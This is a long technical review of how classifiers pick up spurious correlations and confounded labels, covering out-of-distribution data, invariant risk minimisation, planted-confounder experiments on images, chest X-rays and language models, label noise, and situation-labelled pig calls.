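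Differences like this do occur. Shen and colleagues studied intensive care records from 12 hospitals, and mortality was 1.9% at one hospital and 5–10% at the others.

### Outside data that first helps and then harms

Developers often have a few examples from the place where they will use the classifier, called the target, and many more from elsewhere. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) found that adding a few examples from an outside source can lower the error on the target, but adding many from the same source can raise it.

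The simplest case has a single measurement x. In the target, its mean is −μ for one class and +μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. In the outside data, both means are higher by Δ, as if the instrument read slightly high. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which here averages x within each class and puts a threshold halfway between the two averages. The right threshold for the target is 0.

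Suppose the learner merges n target examples with m outside ones without knowing which are which. The estimated threshold then has

- mean mΔ/(n + m), which is its bias and grows towards Δ as m increases;
- variance 1/(n + m), which shrinks as m increases.

From these, De Silva and colleagues derived the expected error on the target, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution:

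½ [Φ((mΔ − (n + m)μ)/√((n + m)(n + m + 1))) + Φ((−mΔ − (n + m)μ)/√((n + m)(n + m + 1)))].

The threshold's mean squared error, its squared bias plus its variance, shows more directly why the curve turns:

(mΔ/(n + m))² + 1/(n + m).

When m is small, the squared bias is negligible and the falling variance dominates. The error is smallest at m = n/(2nΔ² − 1), where its derivative is zero, provided that 2nΔ² is greater than 1. With 100 target examples, adding outside data always reduces the error if the shift is below about 0.07 standard deviations. If the shift is between about 0.07 and one standard deviation, the error falls and then rises as outside examples are added. If the shift is larger than that, even a single outside example increases the error.

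De Silva and colleagues illustrate a case with 100 target examples, class means half a standard deviation from the midpoint, and a shift of 0.16 standard deviations. They put the lowest error at 28 outside examples, though the mean squared error is lowest at about 24 and the curve is almost flat between the two. By their formula, the error is 30.94% with no outside data, 30.93% at its lowest and 31.08% with unlimited outside data. The derivation proves that error can fall and then rise as outside data is added, but the fall here is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, too small to show that the pattern matters.

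Their experiments with neural networks are better evidence that the effect matters in practice. In one, the target task was telling birds from cats in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and the outside data were rotated photographs of birds and cats. Adding more slightly rotated images steadily lowered the error. With rotations of 60° and 135°, the error fell at first but had risen again by 20 outside images per target image. Blurred images had a similar effect in a task with frogs and horses, as did sketches of dogs, elephants and horses when the target was photographs of those animals.

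A further test used CIFAR-10 as the target and ImageNet as the source of outside images. The error fell throughout, though more slowly than with extra CIFAR-10 images, so data from a different source doesn't necessarily raise the error.

The dip also depends on having few target examples. The sketch experiment used only ten target photographs per class. When De Silva and colleagues increased the number of target examples, the dip weakened or disappeared, and they believe that outside data then mostly add bias. This agrees with Ben-David and colleagues' result that data from another distribution lose their value once target data are plentiful.

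Error rises much more in the two-cue example than with the linear discriminant. Suppose the n target scans have an uninformative background and the m outside scans come from the original hospital. The first outside scans help a learner identify the lesion cue as useful, since it is right in 80% of them too. But once m exceeds 2n, the background is right in more than 80% of the merged data, so the learner switches to it and accuracy on the target drops from 80% to 50%.

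### Weighting the outside data

De Silva and colleagues removed the rise by giving the two kinds of data different weights. The learner minimises

α × (average error on target examples) + (1 − α) × (average error on outside examples),

with α chosen to suit the amount of outside data and its distance from the target. In the linear discriminant, the best weighting makes the error fall steadily as m grows.

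The same model also shows how much the outside data can be worth. The threshold has the smallest mean squared error when each source's weight is inversely proportional to its own squared error, which is 1/n for the target data and Δ² + 1/m for the outside data. The result is as precise as a threshold estimated from

n + 1/(Δ² + 1/m)

target examples. As m grows without limit, the second term approaches 1/Δ². With a shift of 0.16 standard deviations, an unlimited supply of outside data is worth 39 target examples. With a shift of one standard deviation, it is worth one.

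In the image experiments, the best α was very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so it was always best to give the outside images a little weight. To use the method, developers must know which examples come from outside and have separate target data for choosing α. De Silva and colleagues consider both requirements hard to meet in practice. When the learner had no information about which images came from outside, the error rose despite data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or pretraining on other images. It also rose despite tuning the training settings, even on validation data from the target alone.

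### When a new source moves the mixture away from the target

Shen and colleagues approached the same problem by measuring the distance between the training data and the target with f-divergences. These measures, which include the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, are zero when two distributions are identical. They are also convex, so a mixture's divergence from the target is at most the weighted average of its parts' divergences.

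Suppose a developer adds sources one at a time, and the latest one contributes a share s of the resulting training data. Let δ_old and δ_mix be the divergence of the training data from the target before and after the addition, and δ_new that of the added source alone. Let c be the amount by which δ_mix falls short of the weighted average over all the sources. Lemma 1 of Shen and colleagues then states that

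if δ_new − c/s ≥ δ_mix, then δ_mix ≥ δ_old.

The proof takes two steps:

1. By the definition of c and by convexity, δ_mix + c is at least (1 − s)δ_old + sδ_new.
2. The condition makes sδ_new at least sδ_mix + c. Substituting this and cancelling c leaves (1 − s)δ_mix ≥ (1 − s)δ_old.

If the new source is further from the target than the mixture is, by a sufficient margin, adding it has not brought the training data closer to the target.

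The margin c/s is necessary because differences between sources can cancel. In the two-cue example, a hospital with 95% background agreement and one with 5% are equally far from a target with 50%. An equal mixture of the two matches the target exactly, provided that nothing else in the scans reveals which hospital they came from. Judging each source only by its own distance from the target would suggest rejecting a hospital whose data would remove the mismatch.

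Shen and colleagues combine the lemma with error bounds that rise with the divergence, such as that of Ben-David and colleagues. But the actual error can stay the same or fall while the bound rises.

For example, suppose the background predicts the correct label in 60% of cases at the original hospital, and we add an equally large hospital where it does so in 90%. In the merged data, the background is right in 75% of cases, and the KL divergence from a 50% target grows more than sixfold, from 0.020 to 0.131, so the lemma's condition holds. But the lesion cue is still more accurate, at 80%, so a classifier that uses one rule for both hospitals makes the same 20% of errors when deployed as before. With a real dataset it might even improve, because it has twice as many scans from which to learn what a lesion looks like.

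De Silva and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they computed Ben-David and colleagues' bound for their linear discriminant. The bound was far above the true error and did not follow the error as it fell and then rose. In one of Shen and colleagues' own experiments, adding data from the three most distant hospitals slightly improved a neural network. The lemma is therefore a reason to check a new source before adding it, but not enough reason to reject it.

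### Using the differences between sources

Merging and shuffling datasets discards the record of which source each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this record makes it possible to tell spurious features from stable ones. In their example, 80% of cow pictures from one country and 90% from another show green pastures. A learner trained on the merged pictures finds a strong link between cows and green, but comparing the countries reveals that the strength of the link varies.

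Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every source, or environment, as they call it. In its practical form, it chooses a predictor f to minimise

Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ (the gradient of Rₑ(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the average loss in source e. The number w scales the predictor's output up or down. If some source would have a lower loss with a different scale, the gradient there is not zero and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

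If the background is right in 95% of cases at one hospital and 90% at another, a classifier that follows it with 92.5% confidence is underconfident at the first and overconfident at the second, so it incurs a penalty. A classifier that follows the lesion cue with 80% confidence avoids the penalty because its confidence matches its accuracy at both hospitals. With a large enough λ, the method therefore produces a classifier that follows the lesion cue. Ordinary training on the merged data would do this only if q were below 65%, whereas this method in principle only requires q to differ from 95%.

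Detecting that difference requires enough scans from each hospital. With 100 scans per hospital, the standard error of the difference between 95% and 90% is 3.7 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 scans per hospital, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

On the coloured digits, IRM performed much better in the test than ordinary training.

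| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when the colour link reverses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training on merged data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The method trades training accuracy for stability, and it comes within about six points of a network trained without the colours. This is a favourable case, with a single spurious feature and the same share of each class in every source.

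If the disease rates were 20% and 2%, as in the pooling example, even the lesion cue would fail the invariance test, because a positive cue would mean a different chance of disease at each hospital. Developers would have to weight the data to equalise the rates before applying the method.

### How many sources are enough

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many sources IRM needs in a model where all the features are normally distributed. The core features relate to the class in the same way in every source, while the spurious features relate to it differently from source to source. There are d_e spurious dimensions and E training sources, each with unlimited data, so any failure comes from the number of sources, not their size.

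They proved that when the input is a linear function of the features, the method is sure to find the predictor that uses only core features if E is greater than d_e. If E is d_e or less, and the sources differ in linearly independent ways, a predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the method's requirement and has a lower training error, so the method selects it instead.

For example, suppose there are two spurious features, the scanner's contrast and the brightness of a printed marker, with the same amount of noise at every hospital. At hospital A, disease shifts the contrast by 3 units and the marker by 1. At hospital B, the shifts are 1 and 3. Neither feature is invariant alone, because its relation to the disease changes between hospitals. But their sum shifts by 4 units at both, and nothing in these two hospitals' data distinguishes it from a core feature. At a third hospital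 with shifts of 2 and 0, the sum shifts by only 2, so neither the sum nor any other combination of the two features is invariant across all three hospitals.

Each new source adds one equation that a deceptive combination must satisfy, and each spurious dimension adds one unknown. The two-cue example and the coloured digits each have one spurious dimension, so two sources could be enough. In a chest X-ray, the scanner, the patient's position, the printed markers and the image processing could all add spurious dimensions, and nobody knows how many there are. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than sources.

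An earlier condition for linear problems, from Arjovsky and colleagues, also requires the number of sources to grow with the number of dimensions. They considered it pessimistic because two sources were often enough in their experiments. In simulations with ten spurious dimensions and only three training sources, their method still recovered the true relations more accurately than ordinary training did. These results are compatible with the theorem, because it gives the exact minimum number of sources under one model of the data, and a method can improve on ordinary training without removing every spurious feature.

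For nonlinear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues' result is more discouraging. They constructed a predictor that uses only core features on inputs close to those of the training sources, and the ordinary solution everywhere else. In high dimensions its penalty is almost zero, so it looks successful in training. On a source sufficiently different from all the training sources, it behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy can fall close to zero if the spurious relations reverse. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, so benchmark trials are needed to determine how often this happens.

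The construction fails only if the training sources cover nearly every setting that can occur in use. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training could then be expected to do as well. *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports a matching pattern in image experiments. Error fell with more training data when the test distribution lay within the range of the training sources, but did not necessarily fall when it lay well outside that range.

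### What has to vary

People who advise collecting "varied" data usually mean data that look different, such as images from more scanners, countries and kinds of patient. Such data can help a classifier that fails because it has never seen an infrared photograph or a certain type of scan, but they do not by themselves weaken a shortcut.

Suppose ten hospitals use ten brands of scanner, but all of them examine their sickest patients at the bedside with a portable machine. The images vary widely, yet a portable scan indicates disease in 95% of cases at every hospital, and therefore also in the merged data. Comparing the sources, as IRM does, would show that this association is stable across them. Adding an eleventh hospital with the same practice would not change that result.

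The link between the context and the class has to vary. A single hospital could vary it by assigning patients to its two machines at random for a while. The scans would look the same as before, but predicting the class from the machine would be right in only 50% of cases during that period. If those scans made up more than a third of the training data, ordinary training would produce a classifier that relies on the lesion cue, even if it could recognise the hospital. The classifier could still learn a separate rule for each period if something in the scans, such as a printed date, showed when they were taken.

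Dividing an existing dataset does not necessarily supply this variation. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing. Dividing it by some other variable can create real differences but can also introduce new spurious correlations. For example, if someone divided scans by whether the patient later had surgery, the disease rate would differ between the two groups, and a lesion could be a stronger sign of disease in one group than in the other.

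## Experiments with planted confounders

In a hospital's own data, nobody knows exactly how well the scanner predicts the disease, or how accurate a classifier would be if it ignored the scanner. Researchers therefore plant confounders by adding a spurious feature to a task that a classifier can solve and choosing how often the feature matches the class. They can then change one quantity at a time and test on data where the correlation is absent or reversed.

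### Waterbirds, coloured digits and CelebA

Three image datasets recur in this work.

| Dataset | Class to predict | Spurious feature | Rare cases in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Waterbirds on land, about 1.15% |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | Blond men, about 0.85% |
| Coloured digits (ten classes) | The digit | Its colour | All counterexamples together, 2.5% |

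Researchers made Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds from another dataset. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, hair colour and gender are already correlated. Researchers choose only which attribute to predict, either hair colour or, in some studies, gender. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) cut each training set down until all four combinations of class and spurious feature were equally common. This left 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA, so the smallest group made up about 1.15% of the original Waterbirds training set and 0.85% of CelebA's.

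The table uses the version of the coloured digits from *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In this version, unlike Arjovsky and colleagues', the shape always identifies the digit, so a classifier does not need the colour.

### Strength of the correlation

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers use a spurious feature even when they don't need it. They divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and attached one extra number to each image to represent a background colour. This number agreed with the class at rates from 50% to 100% in training, but always indicated the wrong class in the test. The digits alone were enough to classify every training image, yet a linear classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as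 the training correlation rose.

The two-cue example can't explain this, because there the background supplied information that the lesion lacked. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two other mechanisms.

**Geometric skew.** Among all the linear rules that fit the training data, the max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 for its true class. Suppose the score of a cow photograph is

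w_c × c + w_b × b,

where c measures how clearly the cow is visible, and b is +1 on grass and −1 on a beach. There are many cows on grass, so a few of them are hard to see, and the faintest has c = 0.5. There are few cows on beaches, and the faintest of these has c = 2.

- A rule that ignores the background needs w_c = 2 to give the faintest cow a score of 1.
- A rule with w_c = 0.8 and w_b = 0.6 also gives both of the faintest cows a score of exactly 1 (0.4 + 0.6 on grass, 1.6 − 0.6 on the beach). The overall size of its weights, √(0.8² + 0.6²), is 1 instead of 2.

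The max-margin classifier is the second rule. It makes no training errors, but it gives a faint cow on a beach a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and gets it wrong.

Adding a single beach cow with c = 0.5 to the training set would reduce w_b to zero. But a larger sample from the same source would also contain fainter cows on grass. If the lowest visibility halved in both groups, w_b would still be 0.6.

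Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version. Their bounds depend on r, the size of the core-feature weights needed to fit the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data. When the spurious feature takes the values ±1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As counterexamples disappear, r approaches 0 and the weight is at least about 1, enough to reverse a typical decision. As the groups become equal, r approaches 1 and the weight goes to zero. In the cow example, r is 0.25, and the bounds of 0 and 3 are loose. The argument relies on larger training sets needing larger weights, which Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed for digits and CIFAR-10 but didn't prove. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

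**Statistical skew.** Now suppose every cow is equally visible, with c = 1. The max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches that classifier very slowly. Its first step moves each weight in proportion to the average agreement between feature and class. If the background matches the class in 95% of examples, the average agreement is 1 for the cow and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the background. Later steps are much smaller, because the loss falls exponentially as the scores rise.

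With an exponential loss, the background's weight w_b settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.47, where the 5% of examples that are counterexamples balance the other 95%. The cow's weight w_c grows only with the logarithm of training time, so w_b is 24% of w_c after 1,000 units of time and 11% after a million. Adding examples from the same source does not change the proportion of counterexamples, so w_b still settles at 1.47. Nagarajan and colleagues proved the same logarithmic rate for every task in their class where geometric skew is absent, and showed that stronger correlations slow convergence.

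One experiment isolated this mechanism in neural networks using a balanced set, made by adding a line in different colours to each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Images whose line colour matched their class were then copied until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copies can't change which examples are hardest, so the geometric skew stays absent. The training set grew from 50,000 to 455,000 images, and the network trained on it relied more on the line. A network trained on digits behaved the same way. Copying is an extreme form of adding data without adding information, but it lowered the proportion of counterexamples while keeping their number the same.

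A change in colour can reduce accuracy even when the colours are balanced across classes in training. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and the rest a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when every test image was green. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a less visible correlation between the animal and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

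### Model size

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether extra capacity helps a model learn from rare cases by enlarging the model while keeping the data fixed. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group was poor at every model size. They therefore gave the four groups equal weight in training and compared small models with ones large enough to fit every training image.

| Dataset | Best worst-group accuracy, small model | Worst-group accuracy, large models |
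| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 74.4% | Below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |
| Simulated data | 71.5% | About 45% |

Average accuracy improved with size in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the large model.

The large models memorised the rare training images, so they classified those images perfectly but did badly on new images of the same kind. Weighting no longer helped, because there were no training errors left for the weights to correct. Sagawa and colleagues note that for linear models, the weighted and unweighted solutions become identical.

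They suggest that large models learn whichever rule requires them to memorise the fewest examples. Their simulation had 3,000 training points, of which 300 were counterexamples to the spurious feature. A model that relies on that feature has to memorise those 300. The core features were noisy, and even the best rule based on them alone gets about 16% of cases wrong, so a model that relies on them has to memorise about 480. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the counts would be 3,000 and 4,800, and relying on the spurious feature would still require less memorisation.

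With equal groups, a model that relied on the shortcut would have to memorise 1,500 points, and in that simulation large models did better on the worst group than any small one. Large models also did better when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise, or discarded majority images until the groups were equal. Size is therefore harmful only when the correlation is strong and the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. The experiments used small networks by today's standards, and the Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on top of a fixed pretrained network, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

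### Counterexamples and total examples

Text classifiers show the opposite trend with size. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) studied natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a training set of 393,000 sentence pairs, the second sentence usually does follow if all its words appear in the first. Only 727 pairs (0.2%) are clear counterexamples. A test set called HANS contains many more, such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" paired with "The manager saw the tourists".

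| Model | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base, pretrained on 16 GB of text | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large, same text | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base, 160 GB of text | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, same text | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Random guessing scores about 50% on HANS, so the model without pretraining learned nothing that helped there. Larger models and more pretraining text both raised the score. These results could mean that pretraining on varied text teaches a model not to rely on word overlap.

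Tu and colleagues deleted training pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with the pairs that share the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change accuracy. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from a few counterexamples, but they still needed those counterexamples in the training data.

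How many counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. The same models learned to recognise paraphrases from 364,000 pairs of questions, of which 247 were counterexamples with identical words but different meanings. On PAWS, a test set of such pairs, BERT-base scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it, and the best pretrained model reached only 42.6%. When Tu and colleagues trained the models on 11,990 examples of each type, they quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, where the sentences are longer and often differ only in word order.

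Training for longer also helped. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when the ordinary test score levels off therefore stop too early. A statistical skew would produce this kind of slow improvement, though Tu and colleagues did not test for that mechanism.

Training on several language datasets at once, the closest of these experiments to adding sources, raised BERT-base from 36.1% to 45.9% on PAWS. Deleting 228 counterexamples from the original question pairs lowered the score to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% after deleting 228 random pairs. Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, one of the added datasets, made no significant difference. The added data mostly helped the model use the counterexamples already in the original data. On HANS, the same approach improved BERT-base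 by almost six points but did not improve RoBERTa.

### A planted skew in chest X-rays

The core feature is often fainter in medical images than in images with coloured backgrounds, and the confounder is an attribute of real patients. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) selected training patients so that a diagnosis coincided perfectly with an attribute such as sex. The test patients showed no such link. For comparison, they also trained on similar numbers of patients without the skew. The table gives the results for sex.

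| Collection and diagnosis | Training cases with the skew | AUC without the skew | AUC with the skew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hospital, heart failure | 479 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 6,412 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| MIMIC, pneumonia | 16,641 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The largest collection has about 35 times as many training cases as the smallest, yet it shows the largest loss. The collections also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But the larger collections gave no protection against the loss, as one would expect without overlap.

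The harm depended partly on how easily a network could detect the attribute. A network trained to tell a patient's sex from an X-ray reached an AUC of at least 0.96 in every collection. To vary only the ease of detection, Jabbour and colleagues kept the same patients and blurred the images by slightly different amounts according to the diagnosis. Performance fell significantly for the two pairs of blur settings that a network could tell apart well, but not for the pair that was hardest to tell apart.

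Pacemakers were an exception. A network detected them with an AUC of 0.97, but a skew towards patients with pacemakers caused no measurable loss. Few patients had one, and the test set for that hospital contained only 111 people, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

### Several shifts at once, and newer models

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, trained over 100,000 models to compare a spurious correlation with two other shifts, one in which some kinds of image were rare in training and one in which they were missing. The spurious correlation, with 1% counterexamples, lowered accuracy more than the other two shifts did together, and adding either of them to it made almost no further difference. This ranking rests mainly on CelebA and a set of simple drawn shapes, the two datasets large enough to compare the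 shifts at equal size.

Pretraining on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of standard networks from 57% to 81% across all the planted shifts. It also eliminated most of the drop in accuracy from using a larger network. Without pretraining, accuracy fell from 62% with 18 layers to 57% with 101 layers, while with pretraining it fell from 82% to 80%.

Jeon and colleagues also tested general models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, without training them on the datasets. These models averaged 82% on the datasets with planted shifts and beat most of the trained methods wherever there was a spurious correlation. That is weak evidence of resistance to shortcuts, since a model that never sees the confounded training data can't learn the planted correlation from it. On three real datasets, they averaged 32%, compared with 67% for pretrained standard networks. GPT-4o scored 58% at detecting tumours in tissue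 images, where guessing gives 50%. Avoiding one confounded dataset is therefore not enough if the model can't do the task. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores do not show a lasting limit.

Some of the earlier results also appear in newer models trained on confounded data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) planted cues in the data used for the final training of Llama 3 models. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, average accuracy on one instruction-following task fell from 40.1% with the cue at a rate of 10% to 37.1% at 90%. The losses were small, but in this comparison greater size did not reduce them. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 4.2 points, and the smallest, with 3 billion, lost 1.6.

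Better pretraining can change which correlations a classifier picks up. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns in MNLI, kept those statistically associated with a label, and then had a language model edit each pattern out of sentences without changing their meaning. If the prediction shifted, the classifier had been using the pattern. BERT used nine of ten patterns, and RoBERTa, which has a larger pretraining corpus, used six. On sentiment classification, the method found no pattern that the classifiers used, so a correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier relies on it. However, both classifiers date from before 2020, and the method relies on language models to judge whether an edit preserved the meaning.

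The newer work does not overturn Tu and colleagues' main result that pretraining reduces the number of counterexamples a classifier needs. Jabbour and colleagues found one case where pretraining helped without any counterexamples. When they pretrained on MIMIC and CheXpert, the AUC for heart failure rose from 0.60 to 0.78 under a perfect skew by race, but only from 0.55 to 0.61 under a skew by body mass index. This pretraining used diagnostic labels for other chest conditions, so the network had already learned relevant core features.

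### Many weak confounders

Researchers usually plant a single, strong confounder that they already know about. Jabbour and colleagues made the attribute match the diagnosis perfectly. In the original MIMIC and CheXpert data, the correlations between the 14 labels and age, sex, insurance or marital status were no higher than 0.24. But most of the labels correlated significantly with age, and many with several attributes at once. Jabbour and colleagues list testing only one attribute at a time as a limitation.

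Weak confounders can add up. Suppose the scans in the two-cue example contain, instead of the scanner cue, 20 independent background cues that each agree with the class in only 60% of training cases. Each cue gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so four together (5.1 to 1) outweigh the lesion cue (4 to 1). The best rule on the training distribution therefore goes against the lesion whenever the cues that contradict it outnumber those that support it by at least four. This rule is right in 87% of training cases, but if all 20 cues become uninformative in use, its accuracy falls to 65%, compared with 80% for following the lesion alone. A test that broke the link between only one cue and the class would show a loss of less than one percentage point.

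## Audits of labels that record the context

Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in their digit experiment at random, yet a network trained on grey digits came within two percentage points of the best accuracy possible with such labels. Confounded labels, such as the "zebra" tags on empty savanna frames, often do more harm because they are wrong in the same way whenever the same context recurs.

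### Random errors and errors in one context

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, half of them from diseased patients, and a visible lesion always identifies the disease. Of the 1,000 labels, 200 are wrong. In one version, a clerk flipped one label in five at random. In the other, the hospital took 400 of the scans at the bedside and labeled them all diseased, although half of those patients were healthy.

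| | Random errors | Errors in one context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule for the recorded labels | Follow the lesion | Follow the lesion, but call every bedside scan diseased |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 80% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the true classes | 100% | 80% |

More data helps with the clerk's errors. Most of the labels are wrong about 6% of the time in a group of five scans with a lesion, and about 0.04% of the time in a group of 25. Additional scans reinforce the wrong rule when the errors come from the bedside, because healthy bedside patients always get the label "diseased".

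A test on a random split makes the good classifier look mediocre and the bad one look perfect. Worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal the bedside errors because the record contains no healthy bedside patients, the group on which the classifier fails. Testing on data from a new hospital also misses these errors if that hospital's records contain no healthy bedside patients either.

The remedies for a shortcut also stop working. Healthy bedside patients with the wrong label support the shortcut instead of serving as counterexamples, so giving them more weight strengthens it. A bedside patient's true class cannot be identified from these labels, however many there are.

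### How much random error a network can tolerate

The best-known evidence that networks tolerate bad labels concerns clerical errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples to the training data for each correctly labelled one. Networks trained on MNIST still reached more than 90% test accuracy. The result held for several patterns of error, including errors biased towards easily confused classes.

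A classifier can learn to recognize digits even when the training set has 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one, because random labels are sometimes right. Of every 101 images of a given digit, about 11 have the correct label and about ten have each of the wrong ones, so the correct label is the most common by about one percentage point. With 1,000 images of the digit, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points, which is too large to detect the difference reliably. With 100,000 images, it is about 0.14 points. Rolnick and colleagues found that the required dataset grows as the proportion of random labels rises.

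The reasoning depends on the correct label being the most common one for each kind of input. This can be true even when 90% of the labels are wrong, if the errors are random. It isn't true of the bedside labels, though only 20% are wrong, because all the errors fall on the same kind of input.

### Pig calls labelled by situation

Animal calls are hard to label because nobody can ask the animal for the correct label. In *Classification of pig calls produced from birth to slaughter*, Briefer, Sypherd and colleagues (2022) analysed 7,414 calls from 411 pigs to detect valence, which is whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Five research groups had recorded the calls in 19 kinds of situation. Each call was given the valence assigned to its situation, which was positive for seven kinds, such as nursing, huddling and reunion with the litter, and negative for the other twelve, such as isolation,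 restraint and castration.

A neural network trained on spectrograms (pictures of sound) identified the valence of the calls with 91.5% accuracy and the situation with 81.5% accuracy. A classifier that always predicted "negative" would be 69% accurate on valence, because 69% of the calls were negative.

Briefer and colleagues defend the labels with an argument from evolution. Negative emotions help steer animals away from things that would reduce their fitness in nature, and positive emotions help draw them towards things that would increase it. Pigs avoid restraint and seek out their litter, so it is reasonable to infer that they find restraint unpleasant and being with their litter pleasant. Briefer and colleagues also point out that pigs' calls were shorter in positive situations, as in earlier studies that controlled for arousal (how agitated the animal is).

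This argument is good for the typical pig in a situation, and few people would dispute it for castration. It is weaker for individual calls, because a pig can be calm for part of its isolation or frightened during a reunion. Briefer and colleagues suggest that some outliers in their data may be calls for which they assumed the wrong valence.

The larger problem is that no situation occurs with both labels. A classifier that recognises castration, from the call or the sounds of the room, can give the right valence label without detecting any emotion, and the 81.5% accuracy in classifying situations shows that the recordings contain much of the information needed to do this. When the researchers mapped how the valence network grouped the calls, its smaller clusters did not correspond well to situation, team, sex or age, which is some evidence that the network does not simply infer valence from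 the situation. But the map is only a two-dimensional picture of the network's internal values. A more direct test would leave a whole situation out of training and check whether the network still gave calls from that situation the expected valence.

#### Checks for age, animal and recording site

Age alone doesn't determine the label, because all three age classes include positive and negative calls. Briefer and colleagues included age in their statistical models of single acoustic measures, such as call length, but the network had no comparable control.

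The researchers also split the network's calls at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so calls from one pig could appear in both sets. A discriminant analysis that controlled for the pig's identity correctly classified 85.2% of the calls used to build it but only 61.7% of other calls, compared with 50.5% expected by chance. This analysis used only four acoustic measures, so the gap between its 61.7% and the network's 91.5% can't be attributed to identity alone.

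Briefer and colleagues examined the recording site most closely. In the supplement, they compared the network trained on all the calls with networks each trained on calls from a single site. A network trained at one site can't use differences between sites, so the main network should have performed better if it had relied on them.

| Recordings | Valences present | Trained on all sites | Trained on this site only |
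| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Both | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| Germany | Both | 85.3% | 91.9% |
| Norway | Both | 88.8% | 94.0% |
| Czechia, batch A | Both | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| Czechia, batch B | Positive only | 97.9% | 100% |
| Czechia, batch C | One only | 98.9% | 100% |
| France (slaughterhouse) | Negative only | 90.2% | 100% |

The main network had no such advantage, and Briefer and colleagues cautiously concluded that background noise had helped it very little. The three scores of 100% are uninformative because those networks had only one possible answer. The other four rows show that a network can predict the labels well without using differences between sites, but not that the main network ignored those differences. At the three sites with a single valence, it could have predicted the label just by recognising the site. The main network was also trained on data from all seven sites,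 so this did not test it on a held-out site.

The comparison also can't rule out background differences within a site. The Czech team recorded isolated piglets from one metre above a small box and castrations from two metres away in a separate room. The Norwegian team's positive arena had a thick layer of straw, and its negative arena had a bare concrete floor, which probably reflects more sound. A network trained at one site could use any of these differences.

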